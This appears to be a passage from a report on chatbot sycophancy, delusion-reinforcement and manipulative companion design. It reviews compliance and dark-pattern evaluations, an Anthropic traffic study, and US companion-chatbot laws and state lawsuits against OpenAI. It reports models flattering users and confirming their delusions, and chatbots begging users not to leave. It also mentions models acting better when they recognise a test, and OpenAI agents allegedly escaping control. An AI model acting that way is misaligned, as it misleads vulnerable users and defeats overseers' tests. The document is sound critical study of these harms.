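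One advantage of using a company's own model as the judge is that the company can't easily complain that a competitor's model misread its rules. But a model that tends to flatter people may also rate flattery as kindness. Suppose that in a hypothetical test, 70 of 100 answers comply and the judge misses half of the 30 violations. The reported compliance rate would be 85%. If the judge missed only three violations, the rate would be 73%.

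The researchers also averaged the verdicts of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the scores changed little. This makes it less likely that favoritism explains the results, but all three judges could still make the same mistakes.

The judges made one mistake by being too strict. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm calls for the assistant to try to prevent it, but also to give only generic advice and admit its lack of training. The judges followed the rule's narrow wording instead of its purpose and failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, although this could save a life.

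The ban on pursuing "an agenda of its own" would be even harder to score, since judges could disagree about whether it covers making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Such disagreement would be better evidence that the clause is vague than that the model broke it. An audit therefore works best for specific rules, such as answering a goodbye with a goodbye, and worst for the broad rules against manipulation that matter most here.

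### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI mentioned "early results on model adherence" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 revision. It released a fuller test 13 months later, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses. Each prompt comes with a short note on what counts as compliance, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt and its note. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

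| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is large and appears in almost every part of the Model Spec. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement is due to changes in the Model Spec, since the company trained the older models before writing some of the current rules. Scores show little further improvement after GPT-5 Thinking. That model scored two points higher than the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, a difference of about 12 prompts, but it was grading its own answers.

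The test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average, so it gives little information about compliance with any one rule. On a clause with three prompts, a model can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view". They also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight rules by importance. A model could lose as much for writing three haiku when a developer allowed only one as for endorsing a dangerous plan.

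The prompts are also short, simple and not designed to trick the model, but GPT-4o failed more than a quarter of them. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and explain how they ensure this. OpenAI has now done both to some extent.

### How often models show dark patterns

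Researchers can also start a test from a list of harmful behaviors, which lets them compare companies that have published no rules. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts intended to elicit six kinds of dark pattern, then used language models to produce more, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt to 14 models, mostly from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then judged the answers.

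| Category | What counts | Average rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting or summarizing it | 79% | GPT-4o, 52% | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% | Llama 3 70B, 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation, criminal advice or similar | 55% | Claude 3 Opus, 15% | Mistral 7B, 86% |
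| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% | Mixtral 8x7B, 76% |
| Brand bias | Favoring the maker's own products | 29% | Mistral 7B, 1% | GPT-4, 64% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | Claude 3 Opus, 1% | Mistral 7B, 32% |

The prompts were designed to provoke these behaviors, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users encountered them. The differences between models are more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never pretended to be human, although it had the same chance to do so as the other models, so a developer could evidently avoid this behavior.

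The low rate for sycophancy is only slightly reassuring, because the category mainly concerns users' existing opinions. A model could do well on it and still call a bad business plan brilliant. The results also don't support the paper's claim that some companies "explicitly designed" their models to favor their own products, since a model might have picked up this preference from its training text without anyone intending it.

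Kran and colleagues also found that Gemini, one of their three judges, rated its own model family lower for brand bias than the other two judges did, which may reflect favoritism. This is only one category, but it is a reason to be careful with tests in which a company's model grades models from the same company, including OpenAI's tests.

### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to see what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, which test questions can't show. The team came from Anthropic and two other institutions, and Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against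 those values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort reality if Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, severe potential to distort value judgments if the user systematically left moral decisions to Claude, and severe potential to distort actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

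Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. The other two severe kinds were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

The rate varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

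Claude most often risked distorting someone's view of reality through sycophantic agreement, and rarely through outright invention. In one group of conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" when users described being stalked by conspirators. In another, users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a false belief had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

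The conversations date from 12–19 December 2025, a few weeks before Anthropic published its longer constitution, with its rules against manipulation and flattery. They show how Claude behaved just before publication, but can't show that it broke those rules. Encouraging someone's persecution fantasy would clearly conflict with the rule on flattery. Writing a requested love letter is harder to call a violation, and it isn't manipulation in the usual sense, because the user wanted it.

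Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in a different set of conversations, those on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers don't attribute the increase to the new models. Different people may have begun to leave feedback, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters.

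In the same feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Cheng and colleagues had found a similar preference for sycophantic advice in experiments with paid participants, whereas these users were Anthropic's own customers. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such replies.

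The study's main weakness is that Anthropic's own models analyzed most of the conversations. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level can separate moderate from severe. The initial filter also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because only Anthropic has the transcripts, but a company trying to protect its image would be unlikely to publish the upward trend.

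### Which newer models improved

The simulated conversations with "Lee", the invented user who comes to believe he lives in a simulation, gave the clearest comparison between companies. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes them in full. One researcher played Lee in a conversation with GPT-5, and the team then presented the transcript to five models as if it were their own conversation. Each model answered test messages after 0, 50 or all 116 turns. The messages covered dependence as well as delusion. In some, Lee declared his love or proposed cutting off his family.

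People with training in psychology rated 195 answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave each answer a risk score and a safety score, both from 0 to 3. The risk score covers behaviors such as accepting or adding to a delusion, and the safety score covers behaviors such as questioning the delusion or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
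| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Conversation length affected the models differently. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 after 116 turns, so a short test would have badly underestimated the danger. Grok was already risky at the first message. It agreed that a double was haunting a user's mirror and recommended driving an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backward. Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer as the evidence of Lee's illness accumulated, which a short test would also have missed.

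The results also suggest that a test for flattery can't replace a test for whether a model accepts a user's delusions. GPT-4o praised Lee only mildly and was the least warm of the five models, but it readily accepted his false beliefs. Nicholls and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from before the updates that made it more flattering.

The study uses only one scenario and, with few exceptions, one answer per model for each test message. The gap between the safer and riskier models is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much, but the ranking within each group could easily change.

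Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, ran a much larger test in 2026, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the number of model versions tested at 77. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models had become far less likely to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. Many replies now suggested seeking support but also gave the user the harmful material they had asked for. A test that only checked whether the chatbot had offered support would count these replies as successes.

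*DelusionEval* (2026), based on real episodes of psychological harm, found that newer or larger models did not consistently show fewer of the behaviors linked to delusions, and that longer conversations substantially increased harmful replies. These results are less encouraging than Transluce's but don't necessarily contradict them. The leading models can improve while others don't, and a model can stop encouraging suicide but still tell users they have made a great discovery.

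The evidence of improvement is strongest for OpenAI, whose newer models did better than GPT-4o both in OpenAI's own tests and in the comparison by Nicholls and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 also did well in that comparison, but no older Claude model was included, so it can't show whether Claude had improved. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than a version of GPT-4o that was a year and a half older. The answers in the comparison date from December 2025 and don't cover later models such as Grok 4.6.

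### What the tests miss

SpecEval, DarkBench and OpenAI's test all use single messages or short exchanges, so they miss drift in long conversations and emotional reliance. For privacy reasons, the researchers in Anthropic's study analyzed each conversation separately, so someone who talked to Claude every night for a year would appear as hundreds of unrelated chats.

Simulated users make long tests affordable, but Nicholls and colleagues doubt that a language model can convincingly play a person in crisis for long. Transluce tried to reduce this problem by basing its simulated users on anonymized patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats. But simulated users have no real friendships or jobs that could suffer, so these tests measure only what the chatbot writes, and other studies are needed to measure its effects on people.

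A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a harmful reply in 5% of ordinary conversations but in 1% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, the measured rate will be 1.8%, just over a third of the true rate. Short prompts with an obvious trap are probably the easiest to recognize. Anthropic's study largely avoids this problem because its conversations came from real users.

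Finally, researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software developers, rather than in the app the public uses. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* and found large differences. When they retested the same API model two months later, its behavior had completely reversed. An audit can therefore become outdated that quickly, and users have no way of knowing unless the company announces the change.

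## Companion-chatbot laws and inquiries since 2023

Outside researchers can test only the models that companies make available, and they can't see what a company measured or ignored before a launch. Governments can demand internal records and set rules. Italy ordered Luka to suspend Replika in February 2023, but US authorities took most of their action on companion chatbots from 2025 on. Some officials cited deaths and leaked documents as reasons for their decisions. In other cases, timing is the only visible link between such events and the decision.

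### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave them 45 days to answer.

The FTC (2025) asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce their own rules and age limits. The answers could reveal things outsiders can't determine, such as whether a company rewards its characters for keeping people talking. According to *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025), the FTC also wanted to know how much time each age group spends with companions and how common sexual conversations with minors are.

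Another commissioner, Meador (2025), tied the inquiry in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* to Adam Raine's death, reports of sexual role-play with minors, and Meta's internal chatbot rules. Holyoak had already been calling for such a study by June, before the Raines sued and Reuters reported on Meta's rules, so those events strengthened an existing case for an inquiry.

The FTC did not send an order to Luka, although three advocacy groups had complained about its Replika app that January. It also sent none to the makers of PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two apps with the most manipulative farewells in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

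The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose", so receiving one is not an accusation. More than a year later, the agency does not appear to have published any findings. Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Transcript* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators in April 2026 that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". In January 2026, a lawyer at a firm that had represented Megan Garcia requested the FTC's internal assessments of harm to children. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* suggests that the firm wanted evidence of what chatbot companies could have foreseen.

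The FTC also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, as part of a separate investigation into unfair and deceptive practices. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reported that the investigation would probably look at AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, so it may have little to do with companionship.

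Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam Raine's father, testified at a Senate hearing on 16 September 2025. The hearing came five days after the FTC's orders, and both drew on the same cases. Federal restrictions on chatbots were still proposals when IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reviewed new chatbot laws in 2026.

### What the attorneys general demanded

State attorneys general sent AI companies two joint letters in 2025. The first, dated 25 August, had 44 signatories and came eleven days after Reuters reported on Meta's standards.

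State and territorial attorneys general (2025) sent the second letter on 9 December to the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Replika, Character.AI and other chatbots. They were more explicit about the events behind it, citing the deaths of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Thongbue Wongbandue, along with a murder-suicide in Connecticut, a poisoning and hospitalizations for psychosis. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* puts the number of signatories at 42.

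The attorneys general warned about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their definition of sycophancy borrows phrases such as "validating doubts" and "fueling anger" from OpenAI's description of its April 2025 update. They defined a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including one that makes the chatbot seem human. This definition covers much more than replies that reinforce a user's delusion. It would include Bing's claim that the year was 2022 and any wrong answer to a trivia question. A company can't promise that its chatbot will never make a false statement, though it can promise to test for them.

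They also blamed training on human feedback, citing the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's own explanation. This is mostly fair, although Sharma and colleagues found that human preferences can also make a model less sycophantic.

The letter contains 16 demands. Several correspond closely to earlier failures.

| Demand | Earlier failure |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release | OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy in April 2025 |
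| Keep a warning permanently visible where the user types | Billie's first messages pushed Meta's notice off the screen |
| Recall a product if the company can't stop dangerous outputs | OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days of removing it |
| Let outsiders test models before release and publish freely | OpenAI produced its own figures on how far it had reduced sycophancy |
| Tell users if they received a potentially harmful output | Allan Brooks found out from a rival company's chatbot |

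The attorneys general also wanted companies to make named executives responsible for these outputs, count safety results in performance reviews, and keep revenue out of decisions about model safety. These changes would address the pressure at OpenAI to increase return visits more directly than another test would.

The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes, and it is unclear which of them did. In the letter, which did not create new law, the attorneys general argued that the companies might already be breaking laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy, but they did not say which company had broken which law.

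### New York's and California's first laws

New York enacted its companion law with the state budget on 9 May 2025, and it took effect on 5 November, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The state enacted the law about half a year after Garcia's lawsuit, but the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit prompted it. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) mentions no case.

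California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, described it as a response to growing concerns about chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The Raines' lawsuit can't have prompted the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee was already considering in spring 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), doesn't mention any case.

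| Subject | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companions that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters | Chatbots with human-like replies that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Disclosure | A notice to every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | A notice if a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors |
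| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, with referrals; the operator must publish details |
| Breaks | No rule | A reminder to known minors every three hours |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to keep it from known minors |
| Reporting | No rule | Yearly reports on crisis referrals and protocols from July 2027 |
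| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The definitions matter for ChatGPT, which people use for both work and companionship. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT qualifies. California exempts a bot only if people use it solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so OpenAI would find that exemption much harder to claim. New York's definition also requires all three of its listed features, so the law might not cover a companion that never asked an unprompted question about emotions.

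California's protections for minors depend on whether the operator knows the user's age, so a child who registers with a false birthdate may get no reminders. A known minor who chats for two hours every night would not get any either, because the reminder comes only after three hours of continuing conversation. The yearly reports will include how often operators referred users to crisis services, but not how many users withdrew from friends or tried and failed to cut down on their chatbot use.

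### A plea not to leave

Suppose a companion chatbot app tells an adult in Albany at the start of the evening that she isn't talking to a human. When she later says she needs to sleep, the chatbot answers, "Please don't leave, I need you!"

The reply doesn't violate New York's 2025 law. The operator has given the required notice, and the law allows a companion to keep talking as if it had feelings. The crisis protocol doesn't apply because she has not mentioned suicide or self-harm.

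The result would be the same in California. A reasonable user of an app sold as an AI companion would presumably know it was an AI, so the operator might not even have to tell her. The rules on breaks and sexual content apply only to minors. Even if the plea kept her awake half the night, she could not sue under SB 243, because the operator would not have violated it.

If a chatbot operator knows that a user is 15, California requires it to remind her to take a break after three hours. The operator would still comply with this requirement if she then said goodbye and the chatbot sent messages begging her to stay.

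An earlier draft of SB 243 reportedly would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. A chatbot's plea for a user to stay arguably encourages more use, but the signed law does not include this requirement.

The plea could still break older laws against unfair or deceptive practices, which SB 243 leaves in place. The attorneys general called manipulating users to increase retention a dark pattern and said it could make a company liable. But a state would have to show that the plea was unfair or deceptive, whereas under a specific rule about goodbyes, the transcript might be enough to prove a violation.

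### What changed in 2026

By June 2026, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) listed eleven states with companion laws, including New York and California, but gave the total as twelve. Arizona's governor had vetoed a similar bill. Most of the new laws had not yet taken effect. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and Idaho's and Nebraska's in July 2027, according to WashU Law.

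Some of these laws directly address minors' dependence on chatbots. Oregon's law requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", which IAPP says include asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". One of the complaints against Replika concerns a similar practice, in which its companions allegedly sent upgrade offers at emotional moments.

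A Tennessee bill described in Mondaq's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) would have made it a felony, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train AI to simulate human emotional relationships.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law on 28 October 2026, according to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and goes beyond requiring notices. Under the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), operators may not offer minors chatbots that suggest they have human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter, or encourage a child to keep secrets or withdraw from others. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but users can't sue under the law, according to Sheppard's *New York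 Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026).

The plea to the woman in Albany appears to have at least two of these features, since it claims a human need and makes an emotional appeal. The ban also applies to any user whose age the operator has not properly checked, and a self-reported birthdate is not enough. From January, the plea would therefore be illegal unless the app had verified that she was an adult.

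The law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, including ChatGPT. It doesn't define "flattery or sycophancy", so telling a child that her poem is lovely might count, even if the poem is good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' narrower definition would have excluded such praise.

Another clause bars operators from offering minors a chatbot that uses information about their mental health from an earlier session. This may conflict with OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one chat to the next. The legislature probably wanted to stop companions from exploiting what children had confided, but the ban has no exception for uses that protect them. The attorney general can make rules under the law and may have to address the conflict.

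China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft from its internet regulator would have required providers to intervene when users showed signs of dependence, and forbidden providers to obstruct users who wanted to leave. A ban on obstructing exits would address the goodbye case directly and protect adults as well as children.

### Free speech, needless warnings and lonely users

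New York's second law seems most vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it restricts what a chatbot may say, including opinions and flattery. US courts are usually more tolerant of rules that require a short factual notice. The federal government could also bring a challenge. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds, according to Nelson Mullins.

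States can reply that they are regulating how a company designs a product for children. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway treated the characters' fake stutters as part of the design, but a ban on opinions looks more like a rule about ideas. The age checks also affect adults, who must prove their age to use an unrestricted chatbot. New York tried to limit this burden by requiring operators to offer at least one method that preserves anonymity or doesn't need a government ID, and to delete the information afterwards.

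A more practical objection to notices is that most people who use an AI companion already know it isn't human. Reminding them may not do much, since Cheng and colleagues found that labeling a reply as AI did not make it less persuasive. Wongbandue had a notice at the top of his chat and was still unsure whether Billie was real. He needed a chatbot that would tell him the truth when he asked, and neither New York's first law nor California's explicitly requires that.

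Restrictions may also take support away from people who have little of it. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification and blanket bans don't work well and could cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Many children could be affected. In a 2026 Common Sense Media report cited by Scary Mommy, 37% of the children surveyed had discussed their feelings or personal problems with a chatbot. The grief over Replika and GPT-4o shows how much adults could also be hurt if companies decided that the simplest way to comply was to make every companion colder.

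This objection is strong against a ban on companionship, but much weaker against a ban on pressuring users to stay. A rule that only required chatbots to accept a goodbye would take away very little support, because they could still comfort someone all evening before the person leaves.

### Enforcement so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have reported an enforcement action under New York's 2025 law or a judgment under SB 243. The duties are fairly easy to meet, so operators may be complying, but the lack of cases doesn't prove it, because a user who never saw a required notice may not know that the law required one.

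States have relied on older laws instead, as Kentucky did when it sued Character.AI. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general also filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*. They warned that any sale would have to address unresolved safety and privacy questions, given how many minors had used the app and how sensitive their conversations were. According to УНІАН, the platform's only known bidder was a company registered in Delaware one day before the lead bidder was chosen.

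## State lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety claims

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and at least eleven other states had followed by the end of November. The states rely mainly on general consumer-protection laws and argue that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a comment by the privacy group EPIC, supports this approach, arguing that no law has an exemption for AI. It is less clear whether the same laws can hold a company to the rules it publishes for its chatbot's behavior.

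### What a state has to prove

To prove a deceptive-practices claim, a state must show that what a company told consumers, or left out, was likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that would affect their choice. Some states also require proof of harm or of what the company knew, at least for certain penalties.

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot "never flatters you", but its own tests find flattery in one of five replies. Most readers would believe the ad, the claim would matter to people who want honest criticism, and the company would know from its tests that the claim was false. If the ad had said only "we value honesty", a court might treat it as puffery, the legal term for vague praise that reasonable buyers don't take literally.

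In Florida, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to their detriment, according to a court decision quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). To collect civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, the state must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. In a separate fraud claim, Florida alleges that safety influenced people's decision to use ChatGPT and that they relied on OpenAI's statements.

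Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* compares Florida's lawsuit with New Mexico's against Meta, in which a jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a $375 million penalty. At Florida's maximum penalty per violation, the same number would total $750 million.

### The statements Florida chose

Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which includes the phrase "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. Florida's lawyers respond, "Not so." They also quote a LinkedIn post and a statement on OpenAI's website that safety is "core to our mission". Much of the other marketing they cite is about ChatGPT's competence, such as ads in which it helps run a 2,000-acre farm.

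Florida's lawsuit mentions the Model Spec only once, as OpenAI's "Model Specifications," to argue that the state's courts have jurisdiction over the nonprofit parent that publishes it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks, had described the same parent in similar terms. Florida never argues that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's published rule against sycophancy, although OpenAI had come close to admitting that the April 2025 update did.

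Basing the lawsuits on OpenAI's marketing rather than its Model Spec makes sense, because few parents have read the Model Spec and OpenAI wrote the marketing for people like them. But the marketing is vaguer, so it is harder to prove false.

| OpenAI's statement | Where it appeared | What could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Company website | Little, apart from internal records showing that OpenAI disregarded safety |
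| "Built with safety in mind" | Parental-controls page | Evidence that safety hardly influenced the design |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | LinkedIn | Tests with teenagers' accounts, though "helps" leaves room for failures |
| The assistant should not flatter users | Model Spec | Tests for flattery, though OpenAI says its models don't fully follow the document |

The claim about teenagers seems the most useful to Florida. The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, and that parents receive alerts only in "limited situations" and only if they have linked their account to their child's. Alerts that a parent has to switch on are not a default safeguard. OpenAI can answer that other protections are built into the version of the model that teenagers use.

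### The behavior Florida describes

Florida calls sycophancy a "design feature" that OpenAI introduced in 2025 to manipulate users into longer conversations. The evidence for this is poor. Researchers had found sycophancy in chatbots from several companies by 2023, and OpenAI began withdrawing its most flattering update within days. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio could reflect flattery, or people may mostly ask questions whose answer is yes.

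The complaint also mistakenly connects Adam Raine's death with OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." The admission was about an update that OpenAI released after he died.

Florida's claims about human-like design are easier to check, because anyone can see in a transcript that ChatGPT calls itself "I", uses emotional language and suggests further topics. Most adults know that it is still a program, but Florida argues that young users may not fully understand this, and that even people who do may believe it is conscious.

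ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT also told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and that he bought one immediately. If so, he lost money because of a false statement, which is what consumer-protection law normally covers. But because the statement came from ChatGPT rather than an advertisement, a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's replies count as its maker's own representations to consumers. Florida assumes they do when it lists ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotive language among OpenAI's deceptions.

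### The claims against Sam Altman

Florida names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in nine of its ten claims, all except fraud. It alleges that he personally decides which ChatGPT features go into production and that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its 2024 launch. As a result, the state alleges, OpenAI evaluated the model for one week instead of the months it needed.

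The decision about testing is relevant because Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely presenting its tests as adequate. The many pages on Altman's earlier companies and his brief removal from OpenAI in 2023 are less relevant. They may persuade a jury not to trust him, but they don't show that anything he said about ChatGPT misled a consumer. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him.

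### The subpoena and the later lawsuits

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that the subpoena demanded records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Attorneys general had asked AI companies in a joint letter six months earlier to test for sycophancy, and they could now use the subpoena to find out what OpenAI's tests had shown and when.

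Eight states then filed separate lawsuits in their own courts on 14 October.

| State | Date in 2026 | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Also sues Altman |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | Coordinated but separate lawsuits |
| Texas | 23 October | Also sues Altman |
| California | 16 November | Concerns OpenAI's autonomous agents |
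| Oregon | 17 November | Seeks at least $2.035 billion |

All eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate, knew or could have foreseen that this would hurt vulnerable people, and told the public the chatbot was safe. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, they also accuse the company of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT. Idaho's attorney general called the chatbot "overly agreeable" in a statement quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*.

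Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, authorities or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The alleged behavior is closer to manipulation than to flattery, because it can cut a teenager off from people who might help.

All eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states also want courts to forbid misleading safety claims, and that some want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

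The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence because the states have borrowed from one another. The Texas announcement in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) repeats a passage from Florida's complaint almost word for word.

California's case applies the same idea to a different kind of promise. Its attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict controls, although its agents had escaped and attacked another company. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) lists a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law among the claims. The case has little to do with how ChatGPT treats its users, but a ruling could help clarify when a company's safety assurances become deceptive.

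### OpenAI's answers and the rulings so far

After the October lawsuits, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks and that its model for teenagers reduces exposure to material about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average.

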